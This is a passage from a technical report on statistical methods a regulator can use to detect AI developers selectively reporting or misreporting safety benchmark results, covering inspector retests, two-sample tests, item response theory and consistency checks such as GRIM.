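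The proof covers leaving out up to half of the results, but a reporter can often succeed by leaving out far fewer. If it drops only the worst 10 of 100 results, the remaining 90 typically average about 0.19, just above the required 0.17. Requiring developers to report most of their benchmarks would therefore give weak protection.

### When the differences are real

Selection can also exploit real differences between datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked thirteen forecasting methods on every subset of a collection of public datasets and looked for the subset on which each method ranked highest. With three chosen datasets, 54% of the methods could be called the best and 92% could be placed in the top three. With four, the number most studies in the field use, the figures were 46% and 77%.

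Increasing the number of datasets from three to six cut the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40%. Even so, roughly a third of the methods could claim first place, and 77% could claim a place in the top three. One method, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet it could be presented as the best on six chosen datasets.

More items within each dataset would not have corrected for the choice of datasets. TCN does forecast some kinds of data well, so repeating the test on the same datasets would probably confirm the result. Similarly, a model might reliably refuse requests about explosives but answer requests about poisons. Its developer could report only a benchmark on explosives, and a retest on explosives would confirm the result.

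Selection can also make a useless idea look good. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) invented a method that throws away the first quarter of each data series before comparing it with others. They wrote a mock report in which it beat the standard method on all 20 datasets shown. If each method had an even chance on each dataset, 20 straight wins would happen about once in a million attempts. But the archive held 85 datasets, and on 66 of them the new method lost or failed to win by at least one percentage point. Dau and colleagues add that an outsider who sees only a subset has essentially no way to know whether the researchers chose it before or after seeing the results.

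Developers can choose more than the datasets. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, re-analysed a comparison of thirteen methods for predicting patient survival. They varied the group of datasets, the performance measure, the treatment of crashed runs and the way of combining results, which produced 288 rankings. Twelve of the thirteen methods came first or second in at least one ranking. In a simple step-by-step search, eleven reached their best position after changes to at most two of the four choices. A developer might therefore get a much better result from a couple of decisions that each look reasonable.

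How often AI developers do this is less clear. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compares the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with the scores they get under a range of plausible prompts. Most published scores were above the median. This is consistent with developers reporting whichever prompt worked best, which they may do without meaning to mislead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' apparent ability on benchmarks that leading developers report with their ability on others, and finds no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting. But it counts a benchmark as reported if any leading developer has ever published a score on it, so it would miss a developer that left out a popular benchmark after one bad result. Neither study covered tests of dangerous capabilities.

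### Correcting for selection without new data

A cautious reader could assume the worst, that the N_P reported results are the best from all N_A available datasets. Komiyama and Maehara use the term "conservative p-value" for the chance that the best N_P of N_A worthless results would average at least as high as the reported ones. It has no simple formula, but a computer can estimate it by repeatedly drawing N_A random numbers and averaging the top N_P.

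The conservative test protects the reader but often rejects honest developers' results. Suppose an honest developer reports 10 of 30 datasets, picked at random, and its method improves results by one standard deviation. The developer has about a 94% chance of passing the ordinary test but less than a 10% chance of passing the conservative one, because the reported average must now beat what the best ten of thirty results could average by chance. A regulator that applied the conservative test would reject most real safety improvements of that size. The test also requires N_A, which the developer knows but the regulator usually does not.

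A regulator cannot always find selection by studying the reported results more closely. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that some kinds of selective reporting leave no trace in those results. In one of its examples, a third of the reported results come from true effects that are negative, yet the published numbers look exactly as they would if every effect were positive and every researcher honest.

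### An inspector with fresh data

Komiyama and Maehara's preferred answer is to collect new evidence after the report arrives. An inspector draws N_I datasets at random from the same source and measures the improvement on each. If the reporter was honest, the two averages should differ only by chance. The inspector calculates

Z = (reported average − inspector's average) / √(1/N_P + 1/N_I)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between two honest averages, if each result has a standard deviation of 1. For an honest report, Z exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. The inspector doesn't need to know how many datasets the reporter discarded.

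A small inspection will miss a small exaggeration, so Komiyama and Maehara also require the claimed improvement to exceed a minimum size. In the example of 10 datasets out of 30, a minimum of 0.5 standard deviations lowers the honest reporter's chance of passing to about 47%, a much smaller reduction than the conservative p-value causes. The minimum can shrink as the number of reported datasets grows.

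One study used 66 public datasets to compare logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, with gradient boosting, which usually does better. On average, logistic regression was clearly worse. But a reporter who submitted only the five datasets most favourable to it could claim that it was better, with a p-value of about 0.0026. An inspector who drew five datasets at random caught the false claim in 959 of 1,000 trials.

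That rate is probably higher than a regulator could expect. The p-value implies that the five chosen results averaged about 1.25 standard deviations, so the inspector would flag the report whenever its own five averaged less than about 0.2. Such a low average was likely because the true average was well below zero. If the two techniques had been equally good and the results normally distributed, the check would have caught the same report about 68% of the time. A developer that exaggerates a real but small improvement would be even harder to catch. The inspector also drew from the same 66 datasets as the reporter, whereas a regulator usually has to find or write its own.

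### A pool of 1,000 prompts

A developer can lower the failure rate it reports on a refusal test by leaving out some of the results. Suppose its model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, a failure rate of 10%. If the developer submits only 500 of those prompts, 30 of which the model answered, the reported rate falls to 6%.

A regulator that holds the whole pool can ask what a random half would contain. On average it would have 50 failures, with a standard deviation of

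√(500 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 500/999) ≈ 4.7

or roughly 50 give or take 5. The factor 500/999 appears because the developer draws half of a fixed pool and cannot draw a prompt twice. The submission is 20 failures short, more than four standard deviations. A random half would contain 30 or fewer failures about once in 60,000 draws. The regulator can also see where the missing failures went, since the 500 unreported prompts contain 70 of them, a rate of 14%.

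Without the pool, the regulator has to act as the inspector and test the model on fresh prompts of the same kind. Suppose the model fails on 10% of these too. For failure rates, the inspector's formula becomes

Z = (regulator's rate − reported rate) / √(p(1 − p)(1/500 + 1/m))

where m is the number of fresh prompts and p is the failure rate in both sets combined. With 20 failures in 200 fresh prompts, Z is 1.86. With 50 in 500, it is 2.33.

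| What the regulator has | Chance of so large a gap if the developer was honest |
|---|---|
| 200 fresh prompts with 20 failures | 3.2% |
| 500 fresh prompts with 50 failures | 1.0% |
| Exact knowledge that the true rate is 10% | 0.1% |
| The whole pool of 1,000 prompts | 0.0016% |

The two rows for fresh prompts assume that the regulator sees exactly the expected number of failures, but the actual number will vary from sample to sample. If the regulator flags any submission with a p-value of 5% or less, it would catch this one about 53% of the time with 200 fresh prompts and about 83% of the time with 500.

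The pool the developer drew from is more useful to a regulator than even unlimited retesting, at least for showing that someone selected the results. Fresh tests can establish the model's true failure rate, but an honest developer might still have happened to write 500 prompts the model handles well. With the pool, the regulator knows exactly how many failures were available to report, so chance could have affected only which half the developer took.

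### When the assumptions fail

The formulas for Z assume that averages follow a normal distribution. This works well for hundreds of prompts with dozens of failures, but badly when failures are rare. Suppose a developer reports no failures in 500 prompts and the regulator finds one in 100. If one prompt in the combined 600 fails, the chance that it is among the regulator's is 100 in 600, or about 17%. The formula instead gives a p-value of about 1.3%, which looks like grounds for suspicion. When failures are rare, the regulator should count the possibilities exactly, as in the 17% calculation.

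Small sets of benchmark averages cause a different problem, because the regulator must also estimate how much results vary. Results that a reporter has chosen for being high tend to lie close together, which makes the variation look smaller than it is. In Komiyama and Maehara's simulations, this made it easier to make false claims and harder to detect them. Komiyama and Maehara left results that are far from normally distributed to later work.

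The formulas also treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Many safety tests contain rewordings of the same request, and a model tends to refuse all of them or answer all of them. If both sets of 500 consisted of groups of five near-copies that always passed or failed together, each set would carry only as much information as 100 separate prompts, and the p-value would rise from 1.0% to about 15%. The calculation for the whole pool avoids this problem if the developer says it drew its 500 prompts individually at random, because it depends only on which prompts a random draw would have taken.

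The best-of-N formula and the conservative p-value need the number of candidates, which developers rarely disclose. Yang and Chen instead ask how many hidden tries there could have been before a published result stopped being significant. A simple version multiplies the p-value by the number of tries, which is valid however much the tries overlap. The top-ranked model on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led its rival by 2.61 standard errors, a p-value of about 0.45%. That lead stays significant at the 5% threshold with 11 hidden tries but not with 27. It could stay significant with more tries if the company's variants were known to be very similar, but outsiders can't measure the similarity of variants they haven't seen.

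Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on that leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to be significant even if each company had tested only one model. They suggest that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they tried, but warn that a declared number does not prove that the company fixed its list of candidates before seeing any results. A regulator could use the calculation to decide which claims to examine more closely. A safety result that would stop being significant if the developer had hidden three tries needs a fuller account of the testing than one that would still be significant after a thousand.

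The inspector's method depends most on both sets of items coming from the same source. Suppose an honest developer's prompts produce a 6% failure rate, and the regulator's slightly harder prompts produce 10%. These rates are the same as the dishonest developer's. A bigger sample makes the regulator more likely to flag the honest developer by mistake, and with 2,000 prompts on each side it almost certainly would.

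The pool avoids this problem only if it is complete. If the developer deletes 50 of the 70 unreported failures before handing it over, the regulator receives 950 prompts with 50 failures, a rate of 5.3%. The submitted rate of 6% is then slightly higher than the pool's, so the developer appears not to have hidden failures. When the regulator has only its own prompts for comparison, it should check whether the two sets contain the same kinds of requests before interpreting a difference in failure rates.

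## Testing whether submitted items are representative

An inspector with fresh data can compare failure rates fairly only if the new items are of the same kind as the developer's. A two-sample test checks this. Its null hypothesis is that both sets of data came from the same source. The test measures how far apart the sets are, then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis were true.

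The regulator needs the submitted items, a reference sample (items it obtained independently) and a way to measure the difference between them. Every measure misses some differences, so the choice of measure largely determines which ones the test can detect. The basic tests don't use scores, so the regulator can run them before it has access to the model. But they require hundreds of items, and the EU Code requires only five samples per evaluation, so the AI Office would have to ask for more.

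### One number per item

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of items on a single numerical measure, such as length in words. For each length, the regulator calculates the share of items that are that long or shorter in both the submitted set and the reference sample. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares at any length.

Suppose the developer submits 500 prompts and the regulator has 500 of its own. The gap is widest at 40 words, where 62% of the submitted prompts have 40 words or fewer, against 50% of the reference prompts, so D is 0.12. To allow for sample size, the regulator multiplies D by √(mn/(m + n)), where m and n are the sizes of the two sets, and gets 1.90. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the formula for this quantity's distribution when both sets come from the same source. It exceeds 1.36 about 5% of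 the time and 1.90 only about 0.15% of the time. These thresholds are the same whatever the typical prompt lengths are, which makes the test easy to use.

The regulator now knows that the submitted prompts tend to be shorter, but that may only reflect their writers' habits. Two sets of prompts with the same lengths could also cover entirely different dangers.

### Turning text into numbers

To compare what the prompts are about, the regulator has to turn each one into a long list of numbers. The usual tool is an embedding model, which produces similar lists (embeddings) for texts with similar meanings.

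If an embedding model gives two prompts the same embedding, no later calculation on those embeddings can separate them. For example, it might place a blunt request for a poison recipe very close to the same request framed as a scene in a novel. The model under test may refuse the first and answer the second. A submission made up of blunt requests could then look just like a reference sample that contains both kinds. Counting features such as fictional framing, language and number of turns would reveal this difference, but not a change of subject.

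*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares model outputs using embeddings and assumes that distances between embeddings follow human judgements of similarity. That is reasonable for comparing subject matter, but two requests that seem almost identical to a person can differ greatly in how likely a model is to refuse them.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

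The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two items. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, gives 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Gretton and colleagues show that the squared MMD depends on three averages:

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(s, r)

Here s and s′ are two different submitted items, and r and r′ are two different reference items. If both sets come from the same source, submitted items should resemble reference items about as much as items within each set resemble each other, and MMD² should be close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.42 among submitted items, 0.36 among reference items and 0.37 between the sets. MMD² is then 0.42 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.04. The higher similarity among submitted items suggests that they cover a narrower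 range than the reference items.

A permutation test shows whether 0.04 is large. The regulator pools all 1,000 items, splits them at random into two groups of 500 and recalculates MMD². It does this 999 times. If 11 of the random splits give 0.04 or more, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.2%. Adding 1 to both numbers includes the original split as one of the possible splits.

*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that shuffling items between the two sets keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size, if every item could equally well have landed in either set. Thresholds derived from theory can be less reliable on text. *ASK-NN* (2026) proposes a different two-sample test. It found that the false-alarm rate of the test's original version could drift from the intended level on real text embeddings,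 and added a version that uses shuffling. If the sets contain groups of reworded prompts, the regulator should move each group as a unit when shuffling.

The same averages help show where the sets differ. The regulator can subtract a prompt's average similarity to the reference items from its average similarity to the submitted items. The prompts with the lowest results are the kind the submission most lacks.

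Gretton and colleagues prove that, with a suitable kernel such as the Gaussian, the true maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only when the two sources have the same distribution. This guarantee applies only to the embeddings, so the underlying texts could still differ in ways the embeddings don't capture. Gretton and colleagues also point out that no test can guarantee a given level of performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the data.

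### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A regulator can also train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to guess whether an item came from the submitted set or the reference set. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. With 500 items in each set, the regulator labels every item "submitted" or "reference", shuffles them, trains the classifier on 600 and measures its accuracy on the other 400. If the sets share a source, nothing distinguishes them and the classifier should be right about half the time. The regulator must keep those 400 items out of training because a classifier can memorise the items it trained on. For the same reason, the regulator should keep all rewordings of a prompt together, either in the training items or in the test items.

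Suppose the classifier gets 224 of the 400 held-out items right, or 56%. Under the null hypothesis, the number of correct guesses behaves like the number of heads in 400 coin tosses, with an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. The chance of 224 or more correct guesses, which is the p-value, is about 0.9%. If the classifier had scored 56% on only 100 items, the p-value would be about 14%.

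A classifier's accuracy at telling submitted items from reference items can be as low as 56% even when the developer has omitted something important. Suppose 12% of the reference prompts concern poisons and the developer left them all out. The best possible classifier would label every poison prompt "reference" and everything else "submitted". It would correctly label 12% of the reference items and all of the submitted ones, which averages 56%. If the evaluated model answers 40% of the poison prompts and 6% of the others, its failure rate is about 10% on the full mix and 6% without the poisons.

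The same fall from 10% to 6% is much harder to see if the developer instead removed failures from every subject. Even a classifier that knew exactly which prompts the model fails on would reach only 52%, because the two sets differ in just 4% of their content. The formula for power in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's paper shows what this means for sample size. With a 5% threshold it is approximately

power = Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²))

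where ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus one half, n is the number of held-out items and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Held-out items | Chance of detection at 56% true accuracy | Chance of detection at 52% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 11% |
| 400 | 78% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 35% |
| 4,000 | Over 99% | 81% |

A regulator that knows which items the model failed would do better to compare the failure rates directly. The classifier is more useful for explaining a gap in the rates, particularly one caused by a missing subject. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining the items the classifier sorts most confidently. If these are mostly prompts about poisons, the difference is worth investigating. If the classifier relied on American spelling or stray line breaks, it has only detected differences in how the items were typed. Standardising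 the formatting beforehand avoids many of these false alarms.

The choice of test can matter as much as the size of the sample. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used seven tests to compare papers about Bayesian inference with papers about deep learning. The classifier detected the difference every time, the ordinary MMD test 91% of the time, a faster version of MMD 26% of the time, and the weakest test 3% of the time.

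### A change of topic or a change of difficulty

When the submitted and reference sets cover different topics, the regulator can often correct the score without deciding who is at fault. Suppose 60% of the submitted prompts concern explosives, where the model fails 2% of the time, and 40% concern poisons, where it fails 12% of the time. The reported failure rate is 6%. If the reference sample is 40% explosives and 60% poisons, the same two rates give 8%. If the model actually fails on 10% of the reference sample, the difference in topics explains half of the four-point gap.

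The other half could come from easier prompts within each topic, which text comparisons may miss. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, studied 1,443 questions from a reading and writing test used for college admission. When they reduced the questions' embeddings to two dimensions, the easy, medium and hard questions overlapped heavily. A classifier trained on the text picked the right level 63% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing among three levels, so the text did contain some clues. But asking a capable model to judge difficulty worked badly, with GPT-5.4 labelling 57% of the hard questions easy.

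The clues predicted how hard questions were for students, but no one has shown that they also predict which harmful requests a model will refuse. Wang and colleagues argue that difficulty depends on the test-taker as well as the text. The regulator therefore needs to see how test-takers perform on the items.

### Running other models on both sets

Other AI models can be tested on both the submitted items and the reference sample. If the submitted items are simply easier, most models should do better on them than on the reference sample. If the developer kept items because its own model did well on them, that model should gain much more than the others. On a test of dangerous capability, where a low score looks safer, cherry-picked items will instead be unusually hard for the developer's own model.

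Suppose the regulator runs 20 models from other companies on both sets of 500 prompts. It sorts the prompts into three bands by how many of the 20 models fail on them, then counts the failures of the developer's model in each band. The table compares two possible submissions, both with a 6% failure rate.

| Difficulty for the other 20 models | Failures on the reference sample | Failures on a submission that is easy for everyone | Failures on a submission chosen using this model's results |
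|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 of 300 | 8 of 400 | 4 of 305 |
| Medium | 24 of 150 | 12 of 75 | 14 of 150 |
| Hard | 20 of 50 | 10 of 25 | 12 of 45 |
| All | 50 of 500 | 30 of 500 | 30 of 500 |

In the easy submission, the model fails at exactly the reference rate in each difficulty band (2%, 16% and 40%). Its score improves only because 80% of the prompts are easy, compared with 60% of the reference sample. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on difficulty would detect this gap, which would occur by chance less than once in a million times. In the chosen submission, the difficulty mix almost matches the reference sample, but the model fails less often in every band.

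A related pattern in educational testing is differential item functioning (DIF), where an item is easier for one group of test-takers than for another group of the same ability. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish this from "impact", an overall difference between the groups, and stress the need to compare comparable test-takers. If more students at one school answer a question correctly, the reason may only be that the school has stronger students.

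Testing companies usually look for differential item functioning (DIF) in single questions answered by many people. A developer's model is one test-taker and may give only one answer per prompt, so the regulator has to match prompts of equal difficulty instead of people of equal ability, and judge the whole submission instead of each prompt.

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure combines the bands into one test. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) examined it as a way to study biased questions. For each band, the regulator calculates how many failures would land in the submission if chance alone divided them between the two sets. These expected failures total about 39 for the chosen submission, but the actual number is 30. Chance would produce a shortfall that large about 1.1% of the time. For the easy submission, the expected and actual totals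 are both exactly 30.

If the submitted prompts are easy, the developer may still have collected easy ones on purpose. Whether or not it did, the reported 6% is lower than the model's failure rate on the reference sample. The regulator can use the comparison with other models to decide what kind of explanation to ask for.

### Estimating difficulty more precisely

Three bands are crude, since prompts within a band still vary. Item response theory (IRT), another tool from educational testing, gives each item its own difficulty. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Their formula for the probability that a model gives the safe answer is

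P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with θ = 2 passes an item with b = 0 and a = 1 about 88% of the time, but passes an equally discriminating item with b = 2 only half the time. An item with b = 1 and a = 3 is passed 95% of the time by that model and 5% of the time by one with θ = 0.

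The regulator would estimate a and b for every item from the other models' answers, then estimate the ability of the developer's model from the reference sample. It would then use the formula to predict how many submitted items the model should fail, and compare that number with the reported one. Unlike a raw pass rate, an ability estimate stays on the same scale when different models have answered different items.

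A single ability does not describe safety well, however. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, while three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm) explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If a submission contains items testing these factors in different proportions from the reference sample, an honest developer's results may look suspiciously good. The regulator should therefore run the comparison separately for each kind of item.

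Estimates also become unreliable when few models are available. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tens or hundreds of models give much less precise results than large samples of people. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by splitting their models into two halves. The 25 items on AdvBench, a refusal benchmark, that were most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme values raised this to 68%. A regulator with 20 comparison models should probably keep to simple bands.

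A regulator should still check item discrimination where the data allow it. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that on several benchmarks, including one on hazardous biological knowledge, a small share of the items provides most of the information about how models differ. These items should appear in the submission about as often as in the reference sample.

### Choosing the comparison models

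Without comparison models, a regulator can mistake a hard reference sample for misconduct. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on original test items and on rewordings. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, even models that served as a clean baseline scored about 21 points higher on the originals, because the rewording had made the items harder for all the models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that translation also made some items noticeably easier or harder, even after they had allowed for some languages being harder overall. A reference sample in English is therefore a poor match for a submission in Swahili.

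The comparison models should be about as capable as the developer's. When Xiao and Cheng used a few old, weak models as their comparison group, their estimate for one mathematics test changed from positive to negative depending on how they averaged the items. The models should also come from other companies, because those closely related to the developer's may share its failures and make a cherry-picked submission look easy for all of them. ETS's *A DIF Primer* (2003) describes how the company, on its own tests, runs a first analysis, removes flagged questions from the score used to match people, and then matches them again. A regulator could take a similar precaution by dropping any comparison model that gains far more on the submission than the rest and recalculating the bands.

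Even with well-chosen models, an honestly chosen set of items can favour one model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a small Mistral model whose total scores differed by only 4 on 250 multiple-choice questions. One did about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. A set in which A is often the correct answer would favour the first version, even if nobody intended it.

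On a refusal test, data contamination produces the same pattern as a cherry-picked submission, because only the developer's model has trained on the prompts. Rewording the prompts can help separate the two explanations, since a model that memorised the originals should lose much of its advantage. Xiao and Cheng's rewording test flagged five or six out of every eight models known to have trained on the test items, but it missed all eight that had trained on the rewordings instead.

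### When there is no agreed population

All of these tests compare a submission with the reference sample, so "unrepresentative" means only "unlike the regulator's items". A developer can reasonably ask why the regulator's items should be the standard. There is no list of all harmful requests, or of all tasks that would matter to someone building a weapon, from which to draw a representative sample, as a pollster can from a list of a country's adults.

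Real users' requests vary by time and place, which complicates using them as the population that submitted items should represent. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examined English prompts from a collection of a million that people had sent to OpenAI models, using MAUVE, a measure on which lower scores mean less overlap. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places scored 0.05. A sample from California last year would therefore be a poor guide to Tokyo this year. Written material in general also shifts. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the text in a single training collection can change over the years about as much as two separate collections differ.

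Even if user requests didn't change over time, they would often be the wrong population to compare test items against. Very few people ask for help with a biological weapon, but a safety test should include such requests far more often than users send them. Many dangerous-capability tests use tasks that experts invented, and no user may ever have sent anything like them.

A low p-value does not by itself show that a developer selected its items. Two honest teams that write harmful prompts separately will choose somewhat different subjects and phrasings, and with enough items any good test will tell their sets apart. If a classifier distinguishes a developer's items from a reference set with 56% accuracy, the cause might be selection or just different writers. To find out, the regulator could ask several independent teams to write prompts from the same instructions and run the classifier on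 each pair of sets. If the honest pairs give accuracies between 54% and 60%, the developer's 56% is within the normal range, even if its p-value is low.

### Agreeing on a sampling frame

Statisticians usually handle this problem with a sampling frame, an explicit list or description of everything that could enter the sample. A regulator and developers could agree on one before testing starts. It might specify eight categories of harm, three languages and two formats, with a fixed share for each combination. Submitted items would then count as representative if they matched the frame, which anyone could check.

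Suppose the frame requires 12% of prompts to concern poisons. A random sample of 500 prompts should then contain about 60 on poisons, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the developer's sample contains only 35, chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. Without the frame, neither side could tell whether 35 was too few.

Fixed shares leave the developer free to choose easy prompts about poisons. Drawing at random from a sampling frame that lists the actual items prevents this, because the draw will include hard and easy prompts in roughly their true proportions. But a developer that obtains the list could train its model on the test. Keeping the list secret reduces that risk but makes it harder for outsiders to judge the list's quality.

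As with the Chinese question banks, the list may be too easy. Developers who write it can shape the result before anyone runs a test, while a regulator that writes it needs specialists in each danger. The list will also become outdated as new kinds of misuse appear. Replacing many items at once makes scores hard to compare from year to year, but keeping some old items in each new version would preserve a basis for comparison.

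For expensive tests, the sampling frame may contain only a few dozen tasks. Sampling makes little sense with so few, and the regulator should require results on all of them.

An agreed frame therefore answers only part of the objection. It gives "representative" a fixed meaning, so a regulator can defensibly find that a submission was not a fair draw from the list. But it cannot show that the list covers the dangers that matter. Experts still have to judge that, and the regulator should keep their judgement separate from any finding about the developer's conduct.

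### Making the tests harder to defeat

A developer that knows the tests and controls the sample can sometimes pass them with unrepresentative items. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) found this for audits of discrimination in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a failure, even when the test has high power against selection that wasn't designed to pass it.

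Larger samples raise the power of every test. The regulator should decide how small a distortion it needs to detect, then ask for enough items to detect it, possibly thousands.

Testing length, subject, framing and difficulty separately helps, because submitted items can look normal on some of these and unusual on others. But each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold. With four tests, a threshold of 1.25% for each keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, though it also makes real differences harder to detect. The regulator should fix its list of tests before it sees the submission, so that it can't choose tests based on their results.

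The best protection is for the regulator to draw the items at random from the agreed frame once the developer can no longer change it, so that the developer has no say in which items count. The regulator then only has to check that the results cover every item it drew, and it can treat a missing item as a failure until the developer explains it.

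## Reported scores that contradict each other

With only a published summary, a regulator can't compare submitted items with a reference sample, but it can check whether the reported numbers could all be true at once. These checks use arithmetic rather than probability, so scores will always pass if the developer described its test accurately and calculated them correctly, and the regulator doesn't have to choose a false-alarm rate.

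### Scores that cannot occur

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 87.3% of 40 harmful requests. The model either refuses a request or it doesn't, so the score must be a whole number divided by 40. Refusing 34 requests gives 85.0% and refusing 35 gives 87.5%, so a score of 87.3% is impossible.

This check is the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised and applied to psychology papers. The regulator multiplies the reported score by the number of items, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by the number of items. Here 0.873 × 40 is 34.92, which rounds to 35, and 35/40 is 87.5%, not the reported 87.3%. Of the 71 articles Brown and Heathers could test, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, according to Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*.

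The developer may have averaged several runs. Five runs produce 200 answers, so the average moves in steps of 0.5 points and 87.3% is still impossible. Ten is the smallest number of complete runs that can produce 87.3%. Ten runs produce 400 answers, and 349 refusals make 87.25%, which rounds up to 87.3% under the usual rule. Some software instead rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit and would print 87.2%.

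GRIM catches fewer made-up scores as the number of answers grows. With 40 answers, only 41 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so a figure made up without regard to the number of answers would pass about 4% of the time.

| Answers behind the score | Share of one-decimal percentages that are possible |
|---|---|
| 40 | 4% |
| 200 | 20% |
| 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 or more | 100% |

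If the developer rounds to whole percentages, the test becomes useless at 100 answers. With two decimal places, it remains somewhat useful up to 10,000.

GRIM can also expose a careless deletion. In an earlier example, a developer removed 24 solved tasks from a 200-task hacking test and reported 16 out of 176, or 9.1%. If the developer had reported 9.1% but still claimed 200 tasks, the score would have failed the check, because the nearest possible scores on 200 tasks are 9.0% and 9.5%.

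### Standard deviations and reconstructed data

Some safety tests use ratings instead of passes and failures. Graders might rate each output from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and the developer might report the mean and standard deviation. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) showed that whole-number data allow only certain standard deviations, and that knowing the mean narrows the possibilities further.

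Suppose 20 whole-number ratings have a mean of 2.35, so they add up to 47. The standard deviation depends on this total and on the sum of the squared ratings. Odd numbers have odd squares and even numbers have even squares, so the squares must also add up to an odd number. A sum of 131 gives a standard deviation of 1.04, and a sum of 133 gives 1.09. A reported standard deviation of 1.06 is impossible because it would require a sum of 132, which is even. Like GRIM, this test works best with small samples and many decimal places. It also weakens as the standard deviation grows.

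For pass-or-fail items scored 1 or 0, the mean and the number of items determine the standard deviation. *DEBIT*, a guide to software for this check, gives the example of 20 items with a mean of 0.35 and a reported standard deviation of 0.18. The standard deviation should be 0.49. A reported value of 0.11 would probably be a labelling mistake, because 0.11 is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the mean.

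A regulator can also work backwards from the reported summary statistics to the data. SPRITE starts with a set of ratings that has the reported mean, then shifts values up and down, keeping the mean fixed, until the standard deviation also matches. Repeating this produces many data sets that could have produced the reported figures. *unsum* (Jung, 2026) provides software for CLOSURE, a slower method that lists every possible data set.

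The demonstration of the *unsum* software uses 130 ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.9. It finds 5,359 possible data sets, so the figures are consistent. But on average, 52% of the ratings in these data sets are 1 and 37% are 5. If these were harm ratings, with 5 the most harmful, a developer could truthfully report a moderate average for a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer more than a third of the time.

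### Scores that constrain each other

Developers often report several scores from one test, and the scores can contradict each other even when each is possible alone. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents checks for tests in which a program sorts items into two classes. A refusal test with harmful and harmless requests is one such test. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, specificity is the share of harmless requests it answers, and accuracy is the share of all requests it handles correctly.

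Suppose a developer reports these results for 200 harmful and 300 harmless requests:

- sensitivity 95.0%
- specificity 90.0%
- accuracy 93.0%

Each figure passes GRIM on its own. But the model must have refused 190 of 200 harmful requests and answered 270 of 300 harmless ones, which makes 460 correct out of 500, or 92.0%, rather than the reported 93.0%. The reported figure would be right for 300 harmful and 200 harmless requests, so the developer may have swapped the two counts by mistake.

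Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so a regulator can reject a reported accuracy outside that range without knowing how many items were tested. If the regulator knows how many harmful and harmless items the test contained, it can use Fazekas and Kovács's method, which tries each possible number of correctly classified harmful items and checks whether any number of correctly classified harmless items would fit every reported score, allowing for rounding. If no combination fits, either the scores or the description of the test must be wrong.

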